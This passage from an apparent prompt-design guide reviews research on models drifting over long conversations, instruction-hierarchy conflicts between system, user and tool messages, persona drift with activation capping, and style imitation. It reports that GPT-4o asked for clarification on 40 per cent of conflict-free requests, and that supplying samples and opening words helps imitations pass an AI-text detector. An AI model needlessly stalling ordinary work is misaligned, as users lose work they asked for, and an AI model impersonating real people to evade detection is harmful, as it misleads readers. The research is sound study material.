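| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

Other recent tests also show models doing worse in longer conversations. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score dropped from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, although follow-up questions may simply be harder. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds that splitting up a question causes another problem when software searches documents for the answer, because the new wording changes the search results.

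### Replacing what the model wrote

Li and colleagues also tested how much of the loss comes from the model's own earlier replies. They took nearly 3,000 finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every assistant message except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the final answer again.

The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, but scores for using software tools rose by 22.3 points and scores for code fell by 13.3. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points overall. On the tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, the change corrected 51 per cent of the failures and turned 15 per cent of the successes into failures. Perhaps earlier code is often worth building on, while an early guess about which tool to use is more likely to mislead. The gains didn't come from shortening the context, because replacing the text of the old messages with "Acknowledged", repeated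 to the same length, had almost the same effect.

The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64 per cent of them, at least one replacement improved the result. However, they could try about six replies in each conversation, so some of these improvements would have come from regenerating the rest of the conversation, even without the replacement. To check this, they replayed some of Qwen3-14B's conversations with and without the edit, and the edited versions scored 8.5 points higher on average.

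Replacing the first reply helped only slightly more than replacing a later one, which suggests that the opening was not decisive. The correlation between a reply's position and the effect of replacing it was −0.14, and most replacements changed nothing. A bad turn can apparently do damage almost anywhere in a conversation.

### How long a system message lasts

Users of early chatbots often noticed that the model stopped keeping to a character or a formatting rule as a conversation went on. Li, Liu and colleagues measured this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), using two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, a 2023 model. Each copy had its own system message, such as "Always reply in French", and the two talked to each other for eight rounds. For each round, the researchers then replaced the partner's message with a test question and scored the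 answer with a short program, for example by how likely it was to be French.

Across 200 conversations, the tested chatbot gradually stopped following its own system message and began to follow its partner's system message, which it had never seen. The partner's messages showed its style, and a model could pick up that style from them as it would from examples.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model was paying less attention to the system message. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, they measured the share of attention that went to it, π. This stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They therefore tried a remedy called split-softmax, which replaces π with

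π′ = π^*k*, where *k* is between 0 and 1,

and reduces attention to everything else to match. If the system message gets 4 per cent of the attention, setting *k* to 0.5 raises this to 20 per cent.

The researchers compared split-softmax with repeating the system message before the user's messages. Both methods slowed the model's drift from its instructions. Split-softmax worked better in the early rounds and repetition in the later ones. Both also lowered scores on MMLU, and stronger applications lowered them more. The researchers tested these methods with only five system messages.

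The rate at which a 2023 model drifted is a poor guide to how fast current models drift. Two chatbots talking to each other may also drift differently from a chatbot talking to a person. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever its training reinforced most.

### Drift in the assistant's character

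A model can also drift away from its trained default. Lu and colleagues measured this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's average activations when it played a wide range of characters and when it answered as itself. The difference between the two averages is a direction they call the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it shows how close the model is to its default character.

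The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects and no system message. All three models being tested stayed close to their default when helping with code or writing, but drifted a long way in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened whichever model played the user.

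Each user message seems to largely set the model's position afresh, rather than adding to a gradual slide away from the opening, as the word "drift" suggests. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. On this reading, the model stays away from its default because the user keeps sending the kind of message that takes it there. The opening can still have an indirect effect, because the user's messages depend on the earlier conversation.

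Requests to write in a specific voice moved models away from their default, while requests for edits, technical answers and practical advice kept them near it. If an owner spends several turns asking for small corrections to Jo's letter, the assistant's usual voice might return, though Lu and colleagues didn't test this.

Their remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the axis. If *h* is the model's activations, *v* the direction of the axis and τ the minimum, the method changes *h* to

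*h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0).

The formula raises the position to τ if it is below τ, and otherwise changes nothing. On prompts that gave Qwen and Llama a harmful character, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance on four tests of other abilities. Capping requires access to a model's activations, so customers of a commercial model usually can't use it. It also protects the default character, so it is unsuitable for keeping a model in the role of Jo.

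### Reminders and fresh starts

Laban and colleagues tested two kinds of reminder on four of their tasks. In one, the user repeated all the pieces in a final message. In the other, the user repeated the pieces given so far in every message.

| How the instruction arrived | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
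| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with a final recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, repeating earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The final recap recovered about half of the loss. It contained the same information as the last message in the second row, but with the old conversation still in the context, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower and GPT-4o mini 18 points lower. A reminder adds good evidence but doesn't remove the model's early guesses. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation.

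Developers of long-running agents face the same choice. Anthropic suggests that they consider starting with an empty context instead of a condensed version of the old one, because its latest models are very good at recovering the state of a project from saved files. It also recommends reminders for long tasks with Claude Fable 5.1, repeating one instruction about tool use after every round of results. Trimming the context may not be enough alone. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building web pages over many turns, a tighter limit on the context raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 42.0 to 47.8, still below the 76.1 it scored in a single turn.

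The gift shop's problem is easier than most of these because its letters don't depend on one another. Laban and colleagues found no loss in a translation task where the model could handle each new piece separately. The owner could still check for a change in tone using the method from the French-speaking chatbots. She would give the model the same complaint after one, five and ten other letters, and compare the pass rates. If they fall, she can start a new conversation for each customer, with the frame about Jo at the top.

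## Which instruction wins when two conflict

Prompts that several people edit over months tend to collect rules that can't all be followed. In its guide to GPT-5, OpenAI describes a virtual assistant that books clinic appointments according to how urgent a patient's symptoms are. Its prompt contains conflicts that are easy to miss on a first reading. One rule forbids booking an appointment unless the patient's chart records explicit consent, but another tells the assistant to give urgent patients the earliest slot that day without contacting them. The assistant must also look up the patient's profile before doing anything else, yet in an emergency it must immediately tell the patient to call 911.

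OpenAI thinks contradictions hurt GPT-5 more than other models because it spends reasoning tokens trying to reconcile the rules instead of picking one at random. The guide gives no figures for this. OpenAI fixed the emergency rule by adding an exception telling the assistant to skip the lookup. For the consent rule, it changed "without contacting" the patient to "after informing" the patient. This removes only part of the conflict, because a patient who knows about a booking hasn't necessarily agreed to it, so contradictions are evidently easy to miss even for people looking for them.

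OpenAI's *GPT-5 Prompt Migration and Improvement Using the New Optimizer* (2025) gives figures for a milder case. A coding prompt calls for the standard library but allows external packages if they make things simpler, and calls for a single pass through the data but allows rereading if that is clearer. OpenAI generated 30 programs with this prompt and 30 with a rewritten one. The results were exact with both prompts, but the rewrite cut peak memory from about 3,600 to 580 kilobytes and average running time from 7.9 to 7.0 seconds. However, the new prompt also named the method to use and included a complete sample program, so removing the contradictions may account for very little of the improvement.

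### The ranking developers intend

When instructions from different sources conflict, developers want models to follow a ranking that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024. System messages come first, then user messages, then the earlier conversation, and finally tool output. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec adds that a later message replaces an earlier one of the same rank.

Neither rule settles the clinic's problem, because the conflicting instructions are in the same message. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says models should follow the spirit of higher-ranking instructions as well as the letter, which here means guessing what the clinic wanted.

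In *IHEval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow the ranking. In one task, they put formatting rules in the system message, added an earlier exchange between the user and the assistant, and then made more and more of the conversation conflict with the rules. The table shows how well the final reply followed the system message, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Context | Average of six models | GPT-4o |
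|---|---|---|
| Rules and question in one user message | 85.9 | 86.5 |
| Rules in the system message, no earlier exchange | 83.5 | 86.7 |
| An earlier exchange that fits the rules | 79.6 | 86.8 |
| Some conflict in the earlier exchange | 68.9 | 78.1 |
| More conflict in the earlier exchange | 59.5 | 73.2 |
| Conflict in the latest user message too | 17.7 | 28.6 |

The models mostly followed the user's latest request. When the rules came in the latest user message and only the earlier exchange conflicted with them, the average was 84.2, so the models weren't simply confused by old instructions.

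Earlier replies can act like examples, so chatty sample letters would probably also weaken a system message that asks for formality, though they might not override it.

Models were also more likely to follow an instruction when it was worded more strictly, whatever its rank. In text-generation tasks, models scored 28.3 for following the system message when both instructions were mild. The score rose to 50.6 when only the system message was strict and fell to 10.4 when only the conflicting instruction was strict. Some models combined the two instructions. Given a system message to list the verbs in a passage and a user request to translate it into Spanish, Claude 3 Sonnet listed the verbs in Spanish.

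Zhang and colleagues also tried stating the ranking at the top of the system message, but this barely helped. Llama-3.1-70B's average score under conflict rose from 14.0 to 17.1, and GPT-4o did worse on some tasks.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and training has improved since. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained GPT-5 Mini on such conflicts and raised its average compliance with the ranking from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent across 16 benchmarks. But an average can hide differences between types of conflict. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, found that a model that does well when the system message conflicts with the user may not do as well when the user's request conflicts with a tool's output.

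### The same words in different places

A system message usually differs from a user message in three ways. It comes first, it has a different role, and it often has a label or wording that identifies it as a policy. If a model ignores the system message, a test like IHEval can't show which difference was responsible. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) introduces a benchmark, WhoWins, to separate them by keeping the wording of each instruction fixed and changing only how it reaches the model.

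WhoWins has 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five instructions that no single reply can satisfy together. Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models: five from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, seven from Qwen 3.5 and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss. They ran the Qwen models with thinking on and off, which made 26 configurations in all, and scored 1,887,356 replies with a program.

In one scenario, a model must write data for a web service, and five sources specify different styles of field name. The last column of this table shows what a field for an order date would be called in each style.

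| Source | Type of message | Style | Order date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's policy | System | camelCase | orderDate |
| Project configuration | System | PascalCase | OrderDate |
| User | User | kebab-case | order-date |
| Result from a configuration tool | Tool | SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE | ORDER_DATE |
| Saved note from an earlier session | User | snake_case | order_date |

With thinking off, Qwen3-8B read the configuration again and used the tool's style. The tool result had the lowest rank of the five and was neither first nor last.

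The next table shows the results when only two instructions conflicted. The percentages are shares of "decided" replies, those that followed one of the conflicting instructions. The ranges cover all the configurations in each family. In the first two rows, a user's instruction conflicts with a saved note.

| Outcome | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line wins, both in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
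| First line wins, in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Policy at the start of the system message beats a later line | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

Splitting two conflicting instructions into separate messages, without changing their words or order, made the first one win less often, by at least 20 percentage points in every configuration. The later one often won instead. A developer could therefore reverse the outcome without noticing, for example by changing whether an application joins a saved note to the user's request or sends it separately. This is hard to explain on the instruction view, because both instructions were equally clear each time.

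Putting the important rule first doesn't reliably work either, even within one message. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models were more likely to follow the later of two conflicting requirements in a prompt. It tested other models on longer requests with several more requirements in each, and it isn't clear which of these differences led to the opposite result.

### When the system message loses

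In every Qwen configuration, a policy at the start of the system message lost most of its conflicts with later lines. The policy usually won in gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained to follow the ranking, but gpt-oss sometimes took no action. Across all replies, including these and other undecided ones, the policy won 51 per cent of the time in the larger model and 35 per cent in the smaller one.

Laddha and colleagues tested the effect of message role alone by putting the same labelled policy first, in either a system message or a user message. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, the model followed the policy over the conflicting instruction less often with the policy in the system message than in the user message. This held in all 26 configurations, with gaps of 6 to 49 points.

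The system role is supposed to add authority, and it may not be the cause of this drop. The software that builds the model's input puts the descriptions of available tools in the system message, so the policy sat beside them in the system-role version and came after them in the other. The drop didn't appear in any configuration of the text-formatting task, which involved no such tools. For gpt-oss, the system role raised the policy's share by 11 to 26 points in tasks other than calling tools and writing files.

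Moving the policy to the end of the context raised its share by 20 to 48 points in Qwen 3 and by 12 to 20 points in gpt-oss. Even so, the policy won a majority in only three of the ten Qwen 3 configurations.

Most of the instructions in WhoWins are single lines written by Claude Opus 5, and real prompts are messier. When Laddha and colleagues put 50 of the scenarios inside realistic text, the policy's share in gpt-oss fell by 15 to 30 points. They didn't test any commercial models, which may behave differently.

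### Three or more instructions

Results for pairs of instructions don't necessarily predict what happens when several conflict. A common way to make that prediction is Luce's choice axiom, which gives every option a strength *s*. The chance that option *i* wins is then

P(*i*) = *s*ᵢ / Σ *s*ⱼ,

where the sum runs over all the options present. Suppose a policy, a user's line and a saved note each win half of their conflicts with each of the others. Their strengths are equal, so each should win a third of the time when all three conflict.

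But the model might treat the policy as binding half the time and disregard it the other half. The policy would then win half of its conflicts, whether with one rival or with both at once. Testing instructions only in pairs would not distinguish these two models.

Laddha and colleagues used results for pairs of conflicting instructions to predict the outcomes of conflicts among three and five. Accounting for whether each instruction came before or after the task improved the predictions in all 26 configurations. The researchers suggest that an instruction after the task may read as a correction to it. Giving each source its own strength helped with most Qwen 3.5 configurations and both gpt-oss models, but with only three of the ten Qwen 3 configurations.

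Much of the outcome is also random. Someone who knew how often each instruction had won with the same sources in the same order would still have predicted the winner in only 44 to 70 per cent of replies.

### Whether the reply mentions the conflict

An unpredictable choice would do less harm if the model told the user about it. In WhoWins, at most 2.9 per cent of decided replies to two-way conflicts flagged the problem or hedged, although the keyword search used to count them may have missed some.

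The models that He and colleagues tested varied more. One of their prompts includes instructions to write an email of exactly five sentences and, later, to make it at least ten. When a request contained one or two such conflicts, GPT-4o replied without alerting the user 97.5 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alerted users most often, but in only 45 per cent of cases.

Models can recognise a conflict between instructions and still not mention it. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and medium-sized models a system message that assigned two opposing personas, such as a buyer and a seller, without ranking them. When asked directly whether the personas were compatible, the models raised a conflict in 96 per cent of their replies, but when given ordinary tasks, they never mentioned one in half of their replies.

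That is still far more often than in WhoWins, probably because the tasks differ. A question about whether to bet a day's income on a horse race calls for a discussion of pros and cons, which a request to write a file usually doesn't.

Another model labelled 45 per cent of the replies as taking one persona's side, 30 per cent as compromising, 23 per cent as answering separately for each persona and 2 per cent as refusing. About a third of the compromises still leaned towards one persona. One pair combined an explainer who uses numbers with one who uses plain language, and almost no replies sided with the first. A developer who asks for both styles could easily mistake the result for a balance between them.

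The way the prompt combined the personas affected the replies, while their order made little difference. The model gave separate answers more often when the prompt presented the personas as two simultaneous roles, and took a side more often when the prompt merged their traits into one description. Lee and colleagues compared the mix of outcomes using total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. The average distance was 0.28 between different ways of combining the personas and 0.03 between paraphrases of the same way.

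### Reading the outcome before the reply

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, looked for the model's choice in its activations. They used 41 pairs of incompatible requirements, such as writing in JSON or in plain prose, and put one in the system message and the other in the user's message. When there was no conflict, each of the eight models met the requirements at least 94 per cent of the time. In a conflict, the share of replies that followed the system message ranged across the models from 10 per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B, to 96 per cent.

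To find out how much the system message itself contributed, they also put both requirements in the user's message and calculated

system authority = share following the system message − share following the first requirement when both are in the user's message.

Moving a requirement into the system message made Gemma-4-31B 45 percentage points more likely to follow it and Llama-3.1-8B 29 points less likely. WhoWins also found that the system role can reduce compliance.

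The researchers then trained simple classifiers on Llama's activations at the last token before the reply. The best one predicted which instruction Llama would follow with 97 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A classifier given only the requirements, their wording and which message each was in reached 80 per cent. So the activations contain more information about the outcome than these features of the prompt, and in these short conflicts the choice seems largely settled before the reply begins.

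Balp-Straffon and colleagues partly reversed Llama's choice of instruction by adding a direction to its activations. On four of the conflicts, this raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system message from 13 to 53 per cent. Another direction, which separated the two outcomes better, raised it only to 16 per cent, so a direction that predicts the choice well may do little to change it.

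### Compatible rules that are hard to combine

Instructions can also compete without contradicting each other. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, call this a soft conflict. For example, writing at least 300 words without repeating any is possible but very hard.

One study added between two and ten instructions to each of 538 requests. A program could check each instruction, and none directly contradicted another. Llama-3.3-70B followed 88 per cent of the instructions when there were two and 66 per cent when there were ten. If it followed each of the ten independently at that rate, it would satisfy them all in fewer than 2 per cent of replies. The position of an instruction in the list had no consistent effect.

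To measure soft conflict, Elder and colleagues gave the model two instructions at a time and counted the replies that broke at least one. For a prompt with *k* instructions,

conflict score = Σ *c*ᵢⱼ / *k*,

where *c*ᵢⱼ is the count for instructions *i* and *j*, and the sum includes each pair in both orders. The average score rose from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten, which the researchers offer as part of the reason for the decline.

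But a score defined this way rises with the number of instructions even if no pair becomes harder. A list of *k* instructions has *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs, so dividing by *k* leaves a score that grows in proportion to *k* − 1. Going from two instructions to ten should multiply the score by nine, from 0.24 to 2.16, which is close to the actual figure. The score therefore rose because a long list has many more pairs, and the typical pair was no harder.

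Comparing prompts of the same length gives better evidence. Among prompts with ten instructions, higher conflict scores went with worse compliance (correlation −0.37), so soft conflict seems to explain some of the failures, but far from all.

Length alone may not be a problem for every model. WhoWins also varied the number of instructions from two to twelve and found no consistent effect across the model families it tested, though that part of the study used only ten sets of instructions.

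Revising a draft helps a little. Elder and colleagues had the model rewrite its reply five times, then choose the version that seemed to follow the most instructions. With ten instructions, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's compliance from 66 to 70 per cent.

### Editing a long prompt

A developer can ask a model to check a prompt for conflicts before using it. In He and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the best at this, with average F1 scores of 91.5 and 87.3 per cent. Claude's scores imply that it found nearly all the conflicts but also wrongly flagged about 26 of the 100 prompts that had none.

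False alarms matter little at this stage because the developer can dismiss them. They matter more if the model checks for conflicts while serving customers. When He and colleagues told GPT-4o to ask for clarification whenever instructions conflicted, it did so for 96 per cent of the conflicting requests, but also for 40 per cent of the requests without conflicts.

The best repair is usually to rewrite the rules so that they no longer conflict. OpenAI did this for the clinic by writing the emergency exception into the prompt. Suppose the gift shop's prompt has grown to include these invented rules:

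| Rules that conflict | Repair |
|---|---|
| Say sorry before anything else. Never admit fault until Jo has checked the order. | Start by saying sorry for the customer's disappointment. Don't say whose fault it was until Jo has checked the order. |
| Keep every reply under sixty words. Answer every question the customer asks. | Keep replies under sixty words, unless answering every question takes more. |

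The first pair is a soft conflict, since a careful apology can satisfy both rules. The second pair becomes impossible to follow only when a customer asks a lot of questions, so the owner might not notice the conflict for weeks. Each repair makes clear which rule takes priority, so the model no longer has to infer this from their order.

A general order of priority is a reasonable fallback for conflicts that are hard to anticipate. One of OpenAI's rewritten prompts, for answering questions about financial documents, lists its priorities in order, starting with relying only on the supplied text.

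Newer models that reason before replying seem to follow such lists better than the models in IHEval did. In WhoWins, when every instruction carried a priority number, Qwen3.5-122B followed the higher-priority instruction in 76 per cent of decided replies with thinking off and 95 per cent with it on. Decided replies exclude those that followed neither instruction. Counting those replies as failures lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score with thinking on from 98.5 to 87 per cent.

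The shop owner should test each repair on complaints where the two rules could conflict. For the word limit, that means a letter with five questions, because a letter with one question would get a good reply under either version of the prompt.

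## How well models take up tone and personal style

How well style matching works depends on what the writer wants to carry over. Format is the visible layout, such as headings and bullet points. Register is the general level of the language, such as formal or chatty, and millions of people may share one. Voice belongs to one person. These two invented replies have the same format and nearly the same register:

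> I'm so sorry your parcel is late, especially when it was for a birthday. I'll find out where it is today and let you know.

> Oh no, and for a birthday. I'll ring the depot as soon as they open. They know my voice by now.

Both are warm, but a regular customer would recognise Jo only in the second.

### Whether a plain prompt gets a plain reply

Anthropic tentatively advises developers to remove markdown from prompts. According to its guide, a prompt's formatting "might influence" the reply, and developers should try matching the two if other methods haven't fully worked. The first of those methods is a plain instruction, preferably one that describes the format the developer wants instead of forbidding another.

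Anthropic gives no figures for the effect. No published experiment seems to have changed only a prompt's markdown and counted the markdown in the replies. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared markdown prompts with plain ones and found no consistent difference in how well five models followed the instructions, but it didn't measure the layout of their replies.

The advice is plausible on the evidence view, since a page without bullet points usually continues without them. But strong habits from post-training work against it. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether a classifier could identify which model had written a reply from only its bold and italic text, headings, lists and code blocks. The classifier was right 73.1 per cent of the time for chat models and 38.5 per cent for base models, which suggests that much of a reply's layout comes from post-training.

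These habits also change between versions. Claude Fable 5.1 uses less formatting than earlier models, and Anthropic warns that a long instruction against bullet points can now make the model leave out structure that the content needs.

*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that a model banned from using markdown still tends to organise its text in the same way, and that this tendency shows up in its prose as em dashes, stock transitions and colons before lists. If this is right, removing the bullet points from a reply does little to change its style.

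### Mirroring the other speaker

People in conversation tend to pick up each other's words and phrasing, mostly without noticing. Linguists call this convergence. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) tested whether models do the same. They gave 16 Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models at least the first five turns of everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, then had each model take over one speaker's part. The prompt asked the model only to continue the conversation. The researchers compared both the model's reply and the original reply with the other speaker's last turn.

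For length, they used

similarity = 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two turns. A 60-word reply to a 20-word message scores 0.5. Models matched the length of the previous turn significantly better than the original speakers did in 62.5 per cent of the combinations of model and dataset, and they reused more of its words in 79.2 per cent.

Base models generally adapted to the style in their context more than instruction-trained models did. Style matching may therefore work less well on an assistant, because the default style it learned in training competes with the style in the context.

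Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured convergence in real ChatGPT conversations. For a feature such as negation, the score is

P(reply has the feature | message has it) − P(reply has the feature).

If 50 per cent of all replies contain a negation, but 71 per cent of replies to messages with a negation contain one, the score is 0.21. This table gives the English results, with everyday dialogues between two people for comparison.

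| Feature | ChatGPT towards users | Users towards ChatGPT | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words (pronouns, articles and so on), average | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Negations | 0.213 | 0.081 | −0.005 |
| Common nouns | 0.442 | 0.141 | 0.132 |

ChatGPT mirrored its users' function words about twice as much as they mirrored its own, and their nouns three times as much. The pattern held in all eight languages Blevins tested, and the rate didn't steadily rise or fall during conversations. Function words are better evidence of style than nouns, because an answer to a question about a recipe can hardly avoid the word "recipe", while the user's next message can move on to something else. But the function-word score of 0.068 is small, and a model can pick up some of a user's pronouns and still sound like an assistant. The conversations also date from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

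More recently, OpenAI has warned that during long tasks GPT-6.2 can carry shorthand from its reasoning, or from other agents, into its final answer. This style is unwanted in the answer, but by then it fills much of the context. OpenAI suggests prompting the model to write the final answer anew for its reader and not to adopt the style of its reasoning.

A model can also mirror the wrong person's style. *LikeBench* (2025), a benchmark of how likeable models are, gives top marks to a model that replies with slang of its own when a user writes "lmao" about a film. That may suit a chat about films, but in the shop's prompt the text nearest the reply is often the complaint, and a model that mirrored an angry customer would reply curtly.

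### The pull towards polite, formal prose

A frame can change a model's register. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measured formality through features such as word length and use of Latin-derived words, and found it highest when the context suggested a school and lowest when it suggested a vlog. But a neutral context produced text almost as formal as the school and news contexts, so the default register is apparently fairly formal.

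Rewriting is a hard test of whether a model keeps to its default style, because the person's own style is in the context. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) found that people's emails varied widely in formality and empathy, and that models rewrote them to be high in both, changing the emails furthest from that combination most. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that people wrote with a model had 50 per cent fewer pronouns than essays they wrote themselves, as impersonal argument replaced personal experience.

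The shop owner can therefore expect the model to show some sympathy without being asked, so a good score for warmth may have little to do with her prompt. She will probably need to steer the model more to get short, plain sentences.

### Whether a rude prompt changes the answer

A prompt's tone might affect an answer's accuracy as well as its style. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions, asking each question ten times in each of five tones. The politest versions began with lines such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and the rudest with lines such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Accuracy was 80.8 per cent for very polite prompts, 82.2 per cent for neutral prompts and 84.8 per cent for very rude prompts.

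The differences were statistically significant, but the test compared repeated runs on the same 50 questions, so it can show that rudeness helped on those questions but not that it would help on others. A difference of four percentage points amounts to two of the 50 questions.

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tested similar openings on 1,446 questions from six subjects with three models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Where rude prompts had an effect, they lowered accuracy. This happened with GPT-4o mini and Llama in some humanities subjects, while Gemini's accuracy changed little. When the researchers pooled the subjects, most of the effects were no longer significant, which agrees with the Wharton team's results for "Please" and "I order".

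Both studies had the model reply with a single letter, so they couldn't detect any change in style. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), which covers several models and languages, links a prompt's politeness to the scope and depth of the reply. A courteous request might then get the shop owner a fuller letter, but not necessarily a warmer one.

### Imitating four hundred ordinary writers

A model may have trained on famous authors' books, so imitating them is a poor test of whether it can learn a voice from its context. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) instead used 400 ordinary writers: 150 who wrote emails at the energy company Enron, 100 bloggers, 100 Reddit users and 50 journalists.

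For each test, the researchers had GPT-4.1 summarise a real text. They gave a model the summary and five other samples by the same author, and asked it to write the text in the author's style. The prompt told the model to copy the tone, word choice and sentence structure but didn't describe them. The summary fixed the content, so the new text and the original should have differed mainly in style. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma-3-27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, and the first four also wrote from the summary alone.

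The researchers judged the results in four ways. An authorship verification model compared the new text with the original to predict whether the same person had written both. An attribution model listed the five most likely authors, and the imitation counted as a success if the imitated author was among them. A style model measured how far a text was from the author's usual mix of words and sentence features. GPTZero, a commercial detector, classified the text as written by a person or an AI.

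This table shows three of the measures, averaged over the four models that wrote both with and without samples.

| Genre | Verified as the same author: no samples → five | Author in the top five: no samples → five | Passed as human: no samples → five |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 94% → 96% | 86% → 90% | 0.2% → 13% |
| Emails | 85% → 96% | 28% → 60% | 1% → 32% |
| Reddit posts | 53% → 61% | 19% → 30% | 2% → 9% |
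| Blogs | 9% → 19% | 18% → 40% | 1% → 7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can partly imitate structured writing, such as news and email, but struggle with informal writing. Their verification scores can't establish that email styles are easier to learn, because most of the gap between emails and blogs existed before the models had any samples to imitate. With five samples of the author's writing, 96 per cent of emails passed verification, against 19 per cent of blogs. Without any samples, 85 per cent of emails still passed, and the samples added about ten percentage points in both genres. Each new email shared its subject and genre with the original, and the verification model evidently treated this as a sign of a common author.

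Attribution scores can also reflect topic rather than style. Journalists tend to cover the same subjects, which would explain why the right journalist was in the top five 86 per cent of the time without samples. The blog scores are more informative. Five samples raised them from 18 to 40 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing and 95.5 per cent for the bloggers' own posts. The samples clearly moved the text towards the right blogger's style, but rarely far enough for it to pass as that person's work.

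The style model placed genuine texts closest to the author's usual style, followed by imitations written with samples, then texts written from the summary alone. It relies on listed features, so it is easier to inspect than the two trained models. But it matched even genuine texts to the right author only 69 to 82 per cent of the time.

The detector, GPTZero, tests whether a text seems human, which doesn't show that it sounds like a particular person. The researchers also suspect that GPTZero is particularly good at recognising GPT models. With five samples, 54 per cent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's emails passed as human, but only 17 per cent of GPT-4o's did.

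### Choosing samples and supplying the opening words

Going from two samples to ten changed little on any of the four measures. This fits poorly with the evidence view, which predicts that eight more samples of an unusual voice would make some difference. The kind of sample mattered more than the number. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, Wang and colleagues chose samples by length or topic, or added the opening of the real text, up to 50 words or a fifth of its length. The table shows the share of texts that passed as human.

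| What the prompt contained | News | Emails | Reddit posts | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random samples | 8.5% | 36.8% | 10.9% | 9.0% |
| Five of similar length | 5.7% | 23.7% | 51.5% | 27.5% |
| Five on a similar topic | 10.3% | 39.7% | 12.6% | 8.6% |
| Five random samples and the opening words | 15.5% | 46.5% | 22.1% | 21.7% |

Giving the model the author's own opening to continue raised human-likeness scores in every genre, even though the detector scored only the text the model added. Wang and colleagues describe this as the strongest boost to human-likeness, but matching the length of the samples helped more for Reddit posts and blogs.

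An opening that made the text seem more human didn't reliably make it more like its author's writing. The share of texts with the right author in the top five fell from 69 to 61 per cent for emails and from 44 to 39 per cent for blogs, and barely rose for Reddit posts. Perhaps the opening mainly moves the model from its usual style to ordinary human prose. The scores also cover only the continuation, so they leave out the greeting and first line, where an email writer's habits may be easiest to spot.

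Samples on the same topic as the new text lowered the attribution score. For emails, it fell from 69 to 36 per cent. The researchers suggest that a narrow set shows less of the author's range, so Jo's letters about late parcels may not be the best guide to how she would reply about another late parcel.

The shop owner could still try the opening-words method with models that no longer accept prefill, since Wang and colleagues put the opening in the prompt and asked the model to continue it. Jo would have to write the first line of each letter herself, which might be worth the effort for the difficult ones.

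### What newer models can do

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, and two tests from 2026 gave different results. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models from late 2025 on 100 Amazon reviewers chosen for their unusually consistent style. Each prompt contained three reviews, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a review of a different kind of product.

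The researchers used LUAR-MUD, an embedding model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts by the same author tend to lie close together. Real reviews by the same author were 0.197 apart on average, and those by different authors were 0.371 apart. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the samples was below 0.265, the cut-off that best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs.

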